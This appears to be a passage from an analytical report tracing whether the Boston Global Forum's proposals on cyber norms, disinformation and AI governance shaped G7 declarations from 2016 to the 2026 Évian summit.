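The forum's first reaction was fairly modest. Boston Global Forum's *Cybersecurity is in G7 Summit's closing declaration* (2016) said that the forum was "very pleased" with the leaders' statement and that its experts had submitted the Ise-Shima Norms. A longer article, Boston Global Forum's *G7 leaders approve historic cybersecurity agreement* (2016), acknowledged that "a number of organizations" had sent the leaders recommendations. Neither article directly claimed that the G7 had adopted the forum's proposals, though readers could easily get that impression from seeing the proposals and the G7's statement side by side.

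The longer article overstated the agreement's novelty. Paul Merrion, a reporter for the Washington publication Roll Call, had called it the G7's first separate agreement on cybersecurity, data protection and internet governance, but the forum called it the first such international agreement of any kind. Yet in the annex, the G7 encouraged more states to join an existing treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

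The forum also celebrated two G7 positions that Savage and colleagues had not requested. It quoted the G7's support for "Privacy by Design", the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the start, and its opposition to unjustified rules that force companies to keep data within a country. Four of the sentences the forum quoted appear word for word in the ICT ministers' declaration of 30 April.

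Savage was more interested in what the agreement meant than in who had inspired it. He told Merrion that it sounded innocuous but was "actually very significant", because nations had recognised that they needed to help one another. He thought the passage on data was aimed mostly at China, and said it would not affect the country immediately but was "a talking point".

The strongest claim came from Savage's university department. On 15 June, Brown CS News wrote in *Congressional Quarterly Roll Call Documents John Savage's Contribution To A Historic International* (2016) that the declaration "draws on the work of Savage and his colleagues". The article cited no G7 official and was promoting one of the department's own professors. It also reported that the leaders had placed cyberspace under "the rule of national law", when they had affirmed international law. Such a serious mistake about the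 declaration's main legal point is a reason not to rely on the article for the declaration's origins.

Later in 2016, the forum's contributors were less satisfied. In *Preventing Cyber Conflict*, a paper for the forum's Global Cybersecurity Day, Cytryn, Choucri and colleagues (2016) wrote that the "formal communiqué" contained no statements on cyber conflict. This is defensible if they meant only the main declaration, but the annex covers armed attack and supports measures to "reduce the risk of conflict". Meyer's criticism was more precise: the G7 had discussed when states could respond to cyberattacks with force but had not made a peaceful cyberspace one of its goals.

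The complaint weakens any claim that the forum influenced the G7, because several of the people who had made the forum's fourth request, to reduce the risk of cyber conflict, now thought the G7 had ignored the subject. Cytryn and colleagues nevertheless referred to "the G7 Ise-Shima norms" and listed them separately from the GGE and G20 norms, which could reasonably lead a reader who had not checked the declaration to think that the G7 had adopted its own set.

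### The Taormina Plan on cyber conflict

The forum's report for the 2017 summit in Italy reused much of the text by Cytryn and colleagues, including the complaint about the communiqué and the reference to the G7's Ise-Shima norms. The forum called the report's two halves the Taormina Plan to Prevent Cyber Conflict and the Taormina Plan to Combat Fake News.

The first half begins with the danger that an army could misread hidden software it finds in its systems. The same software can spy on a system or disable it, and the army may not know which it was meant to do. If it turned up in a nuclear missile facility, a commander might fear losing the missiles and decide to launch them first. The forum therefore wanted each country to name publicly the kinds of assets it considered critical, such as power or banking, and other countries to agree not to plant any software in them during peacetime.

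The forum's rule goes further than the GGE norms, which prohibit intentional damage to critical infrastructure, because it would apply even if the software did nothing. Governments would not have to guess at an intruder's purpose. But intelligence agencies would have to give up a way of spying, and other governments would have trouble checking that they had.

The forum asked the G7 to create a Taormina Commission to promote this rule. The commission would also share detailed security knowledge and methods of tracing attacks, encourage national centres for reducing risk, and help them hold joint exercises. The forum thought a formal treaty might eventually be advisable.

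On 11 April 2017 in Lucca, 20 days before the date on the forum's report, the foreign ministers of the G7 (2017) adopted a Declaration on Responsible States Behavior in Cyberspace. They warned of escalation and retaliation, called conflict between states over cyber incidents "a pressing issue", and supported communication channels for managing crises. The forum's report does not mention the declaration and still presents cyber conflict as a gap in the G7's work.

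The Lucca declaration is also the closest the G7 came to meeting the forum's main request of 2016. It lists twelve norms and encourages other states to make similar commitments. The first eleven are the GGE's, and the twelfth is the G20's sentence on stolen business secrets. Savage and colleagues had wanted the G7 to promote roughly this package. However, the ministers credited the norms to the GGE and the G20, did not call them the Ise-Shima Norms and included nothing from the ethics code. The G20 had already put the GGE's norms together with its own in 2015.

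Some of the ministers' positions conflicted with the forum's. The forum suggested that an international centre might one day investigate who was behind attacks, and it accepted that states might have to surrender some sovereignty. The ministers insisted that each state was free to decide for itself who was responsible. They also affirmed that a victim could sometimes respond with cyber operations, and that norms did not restrict actions otherwise allowed by international law. A government that held those views was unlikely to accept a blanket ban on planting software.

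The crisis channels resemble the "hot lines" that Cytryn and colleagues had proposed in 2016, before the Lucca meeting. But the GGE had already recommended that countries name contacts for serious incidents, and the ministers wanted to develop the channels through existing bodies such as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A contributor to Security Affairs' *G7 Declaration on Responsible States Behavior in Cyberspace* claimed to have belonged to the group that worked on the norms. No similar account has emerged from anyone involved in the drafting about the forum's proposals.

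The leaders of the G7 (2017) endorsed the Lucca declaration in their Taormina communiqué. There is no sign that the G7 ever created the Taormina Commission. Digital Watch's *G7 foreign ministers adopt the 'Dinard Declaration on the Cyber Norm Initiative'* describes a scheme the G7's foreign ministers later launched to exchange best practices and lessons on carrying out the norms. This overlaps a little with the commission's task of sharing knowledge, but the exchange is voluntary and covers norms that governments had already agreed.

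### The Taormina Plan on fake news

The second half of the report is less specific. The forum wanted governments to commit to fighting fabricated news and to cooperate in finding its sources, since research indicated that a fairly small number of websites produced most of it. It cited a team based in Britain that had found a cluster of more than 500,000 linked automated accounts on Twitter. The forum also wanted governments to press social media companies to identify and block fabricated news sites, help reliable news organisations, support detection software and teach people to judge what they read.

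The forum recognised that correcting false stories can backfire, because people tend to believe what suits their politics. It thought one of the most effective responses was for politicians from opposing parties to condemn a false story together. This is sensible, but it requires politicians to give up an advantage when the story hurts their opponents, and the forum did not explain what would persuade them to do so.

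The proposals are mostly general, so similar language in a G7 text would be weak evidence that it came from the forum. The G7 had also raised the subject before the forum did. In April 2016 its foreign ministers expressed concern about disinformation in Russian state-controlled media. At Lucca a year later, they were increasingly worried about "cyber-enabled interference in democratic processes", according to MeriTalk's *G7 Adopts Responsible State Behavior Norms in Cyberspace*.

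The Lucca declaration repeats that concern but has no measures on social media companies, news organisations or media education. The leaders came closer to the forum's call for cooperation between states in 2018, when they agreed on a mechanism for responding to foreign threats to democracy. By then, however, the G7's own ministers had been raising the problem for two years.

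## What has the forum proposed on artificial intelligence since 2018, and did the G7 adopt it?

In 2018 the forum asked G7 leaders to ban autonomous weapons, and in 2019 it urged them to use AI to run their governments better. The leaders took up neither idea at those summits. Their 2018 promises on privacy, transparency and human control of AI resemble parts of the forum's report, but G7 ministers had agreed on much of that language four weeks before Canada's consul general received the report.

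### The seven layers

The 2018 report is a short scheme for governing AI, from general principles down to business products. In *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy*, Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018) called it "aspirational and even idealistic". "Next Generation Democracy" is a programme of the World Leadership Alliance–Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers that worked with the forum on AIWS. The layers are:

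1. Charter and principles: rules of conduct for AI systems, or "AI Citizens".
2. Ethical frameworks: AI should be honest, respect dignity, privacy and the environment, promote tolerance, and follow the ethics codes of the UN and UNESCO.
3. Standards: a committee would develop standards for building AI, covering data and the responsibilities of developers.
4. Laws: AIWS would advise political leaders on turning the first three layers into legislation.
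5. International agreements: governments would write the same rules into treaties and conventions.
6. Public services and policymaking: AI would give leaders data, evaluations and suggestions, while humans continued to lead.
7. Business applications: companies would help develop best practices for products such as self-driving cars and home assistants.

The report defines an AI Citizen as any object with the characteristics of AI, so the term would cover a spam filter as well as a self-driving car. The report lists only duties for AI Citizens, not rights, despite the name. An AI Citizen may not endanger anyone's health, safety, dignity or freedom, or break the laws and social norms of the society where it operates. It must be transparent enough for people to see that it will not do these things, and it must undergo regular audits.

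These duties can conflict. If a repressive government deployed an AI system, obeying the law might require the system to restrict people's freedom. The second layer deals with this by requiring AI to serve only ethical people, groups and governments, but Dukakis and colleagues did not say who would decide which ones are ethical.

The audit rule is the closest of the four to something a regulator could enforce. But the report does not specify who would do the audits, how often, against what standard, or what would happen to a system that failed. It also does not distinguish between a system that recommends films and one that flies aircraft.

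The fifth layer contains the report's only direct request to the G7 leaders. Dukakis and colleagues wanted them to sign an agreement prohibiting the development of autonomous AI weapons and requiring that AI be developed "only for peaceful purposes". The request is specific enough for a leader to accept or refuse, but it includes no definition of an autonomous weapon and no method of checking that states comply.

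The second half of the request also goes much further than the first. A rule that AI must be peaceful would ban even military uses in which a human makes every decision, such as planning supplies or analysing satellite images. Six of the seven G7 countries belong to NATO, so the leaders were unlikely to accept such a rule. The forum also planned to work with the UN on an "AI Peace Treaty" modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons.

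Much of the rest describes work the forum would do itself. A committee would collect information on threats from AI, publish an index of them and report on whether governments and companies respected ethics codes. The forum planned to complete all seven layers by 20 February 2020 and later apply them in an AIWS court, university, healthcare system and public transport system. In a 2023 paper, the forum still presented the model as a guide for policymakers but did not say that the model was complete.

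### What the leaders agreed at Charlevoix

On 9 June 2018, the G7 leaders adopted the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of 12 numbered points. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) of the G7 Research Group divided it into 23 separate commitments and counted 24 on AI at the whole summit. The forum's proposals can be checked one at a time against his list.

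None of the commitments bans weapons, treats AI systems as citizens or requires audits. The closest they come to an audit is a promise to "foster initiatives that promote safety and transparency" and encouragement for companies to address accountability. The leaders preferred voluntary codes of conduct and industry-led work to binding rules. They also left out the use of AI in government, the subject of the forum's sixth layer, and did not mention democracy.

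The forum and the leaders agreed that AI should respect privacy and be transparent, and that humans should keep some control over it. But the G7's innovation ministers had already covered these subjects in Montréal on 27 and 28 March, according to the G7's *Chairs' Summary* (2018). Their statement supported "mechanisms to ensure the accountability of AI systems", safe design and guidance on when humans should intervene in AI decisions. The leaders cited this statement by name, and the first of their 12 points repeats a long passage from it almost word for word. Canada and France had reaffirmed the ministers' statement two days before the leaders issued their points, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

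The leaders gave more attention than the ministers to women's role in AI. Kirton counts eight commitments that promote gender equality, including support for unpaid caregivers, most of whom are women. This emphasis probably came from Canada, the host, because gender equality was already a main theme of its meeting in March and the forum's report does not discuss it.

### Japan's earlier proposal

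G7 governments began discussing rules for AI before the forum did. Japan proposed a draft list of principles for AI research and development when it hosted the G7's communications ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, according to *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* by the University of Tokyo's Technology Governance Policy Research Unit. Sanae Takaichi reportedly led the proposal, which is consistent with her being Japan's communications minister at the time, but the research unit does not name her. The forum's AIWS programme began 19 months after the meeting.

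The research unit, which is part of a Japanese university and may favor Japan, credited the draft with drawing international attention to AI governance. The G7 ministers' statement from Montréal supports that claim. The ministers wrote that they were building on "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu", and they mentioned Japan's research guidelines as an example of the discussions that followed. The forum's proposals lack this kind of credit from a G7 source.

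The forum later claimed a larger part in this history. The Boston Global Forum's *Dialog between EU, US, Japanese, and Australian leaders on regulation on AI* (2021), a notice congratulating the European Commission on its proposed AI Act, says that the forum "introduced this concept" in 2017. It adds that the forum's initiative "was warmly welcomed as the Initiative for G7 Summit in Canada in 2018".

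The forum did not name anyone who had welcomed the report. It may have meant the consul general, David Alward, or the audience at Harvard, who could well have liked it. But neither the Charlevoix text nor Kirton's history of the G7's work on AI mentions the forum. Kirton's omission is fairly weak evidence, since he gives most of the credit to Canada and leaves out even Japan's 2016 proposal.

### The brief for Biarritz

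In April 2019 the forum shifted its focus from controlling AI to its benefits for government. In *AIWS-G7 Summit Initiative 2019*, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) argued that debates about AI had concentrated on jobs and largely neglected how it could improve governing. They wanted AI to help officials make decisions and give citizens a larger voice, and they said the G7 countries were among those best placed to pioneer this. The ten contributors included Vaira Vike-Freiberga, president of the Club de Madrid alliance, and Kazuo Yano, an engineer at Hitachi.

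The brief has three parts, which the forum called AI-Government, AI-Citizen and AI Government Index. AI-Government is the use of AI in public services and official decisions. The forum's *Issue of 2019* (2019) said an efficient version would need a National Decision Making and Data Center to gather and analyse "massive amounts of data" for providing public services and evaluating programmes and officials. Governments would also need rules for automated services, ways to assess leaders' performance and channels for feedback from civil society.

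This proposal is much more concrete than most of the 2018 model, so it would be easy to recognise in a G7 text. It would also be hard to carry out. The same centre would hold large amounts of data and use it to judge the officials who run the government, so much would depend on who controlled the centre.

The term "AI-Citizen" seems to have changed meaning since 2018, when it referred to a machine. The brief aims for a "more responsible and empowered citizenry", so the term now probably refers to people. Thomas Patterson presented the brief at a conference in Washington in June 2019, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Prof. Thomas Patterson will present the AI World Society* (2019). The Boston Global Forum reported that he described AI-Citizen as a new concept alongside AI-Government, which affects the public through better services such as health care and education.

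The Michael Dukakis Institute had outlined a forerunner to the AI Government Index, the Government AIWS Ethics and Practices Index. That index had to allow for governments' different frameworks and norms. A public comparison could pressure governments that lag behind, but only if they accept how it measures them.

Kirton counts one commitment on AI at the Biarritz summit that August. The leaders promised to continue exploring ways to share research results and best practices on AI and to bring together international initiatives. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) traces this commitment to the summit's strategy on digital transformation. The commitment does not mention AI in government, a larger voice for citizens or an index. An index might help governments share best practices, but almost any report on AI would too. Kirton records full compliance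 with the promise, which required the leaders only to keep exploring.

The G7 took up AI in government in 2025, when the leaders at Kananaskis asked ministers to explore investments for "accelerating public sector AI adoption", including large language models. This overlaps with AI-Government, but it came six years after the brief, when governments had many other reasons to be interested in such models. The passage Kirton quotes does not mention a national data centre or a rating of governments.

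### From Cornwall to Hiroshima

The 2019 brief appears to be the last formal report the forum sent to a G7 summit. The forum's later work on AI includes a "Social Contract for the AI Age", published in September 2020, and a draft framework for an international accord on AI in April 2021. The forum presented both as general proposals.

After the G7 leaders met in Cornwall, England, from 11 to 13 June 2021, the Boston Global Forum's *From G7 Summit Cornwall 2021* (2021) announced that participants in a "Policy Lab" with the Club de Madrid would contribute "initiatives and action plans" for G7 governments and for the November summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI is an international body that France and Canada had promoted through the G7. The forum moved the lab from 22 to 24 June to 7 to 9 September, though even the original dates fell after the Cornwall summit.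 The announcement named no official who had asked for the plans.

AI returned to the centre of the G7's work in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. The Michael Dukakis Institute reposted *Japan can lead the G-7 toward an AI governance agreement*, an article from the Japanese news company Nikkei. The article urged Japan to take the lead at the coming summit, which Japan later did. It describes a US framework for managing AI risks as unfinished, so it probably dates from before the government published that framework in January 2023. The article offered no rules for the G7 to adopt, and the institute's copy does not name the author, so it is unclear whether the idea came from anyone at the forum.

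The forum had a chance to supply those rules at its Tokyo conference on 5 April. In *Japan's Prominence in the New Age of Global Enlightenment*, Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues (2023) warned that ChatGPT and similar systems needed "a strong regulatory framework". They listed 14 elements of such a framework, including transparency, data privacy, bias and liability, but left the detailed descriptions for later. The list includes liability and jurisdiction twice and ends with "other criteria". The paper discusses cooperation among democracies but does not mention the G7.

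A week earlier, the University of Tokyo's research unit had published proposals addressed to the G7. The unit called for international standards for assessing AI risks, more research on how people and AI work together, better public education and support for discussion forums. At Hiroshima the leaders committed to developing AI standards with outside groups, which matches the university's proposals more closely than the forum's list. But many organisations wanted AI standards by then, so the match does not show that the university influenced the summit either.

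On 26 April, 23 days before the summit, the forum held another conference at Harvard and issued a statement on "The Urgency for Government Action". The statement, which appears with *Remarks of Governor Dukakis to honor Sanae Takaichi* (Dukakis, 2023), was a general call to governments, companies and civic groups.

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had more immediate reasons to act. He told a government panel on AI that Japan should use its chairmanship to help establish rules, according to the Japanese news site Nordot. Governments were then trying to use systems like ChatGPT while limiting the risks to privacy. The G7's digital ministers also discussed responsible AI shortly before the leaders met, according to *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

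The leaders then told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 working group on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. It led to international guidelines and a code of conduct. Even the forum's coordinator in Japan, Yasuhide Nakayama, credited his country, telling the forum in 2024, "We have initiated the 'Hiroshima AI Process' through the G7 Hiroshima Summit". He praised AIWS for its contribution to global AI policy in general but did not connect it with the Hiroshima process.

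In 2024 and 2025, the G7 made its largest sets of AI commitments since Charlevoix. Kirton counts 25 in 2024, and the 2025 leaders' statement on AI alone contained 47.

### The AIWS Trust Order and the Évian summit

The forum found a new connection with the G7 in June 2026. In a white paper that March, it had introduced the AIWS Trust Order, a plan for standards, ratings and safeguards to establish which AI systems people can trust. It formally launched the plan in Tokyo on 12 June.

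On the same day, by the forum's account, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, citing national security. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic had to suspend access for all its customers to comply. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

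The leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, delegates and US officials discussed a plan to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One source said the partners could be countries or companies. The partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

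The scheme does not appear in the AI passage of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to examine the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about the most advanced models.

Four days after the summit, the Boston Global Forum's *The Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026) said that other countries were "now arriving at the very questions" the forum had tried to address earlier in the year. It also acknowledged that the G7 debate and the forum's Trust Order "are not the same thing". The G7 was discussing who could use the best models, while the Trust Order was about the standards and responsibilities that should govern them.

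The forum claims to have seen the issue early, not to have influenced the G7, and the dates are consistent with that. But the US ban is enough to explain why the G7 took up the question, since allies that had just lost access wanted it back. The shared word "trust" is weak evidence of a deeper connection, because G7 leaders had already set "trustworthy AI" as a goal in 2023, and the forum's Tokyo paper that year mentioned "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese idea in trade negotiations.

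A second article, the Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* (2026), covered the leaders' lunch with AI executives. Citing CNBC, it reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a US-led coalition, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum to set standards for testing advanced systems. The forum noted that no binding commitments emerged, but argued that the executives had come to recognize, as AIWS had, that access to AI is fragile without trust.

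The summit came closest to the Trust Order with a plan that neither article mentions. At the summit's close, Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* that several democracies would build a platform to set common AI standards and share information on security risks. Ministers were to finish the work in September. Macron described the plan as a step beyond GPAI and a response to the dangers of the most advanced models, and he did not mention the forum.
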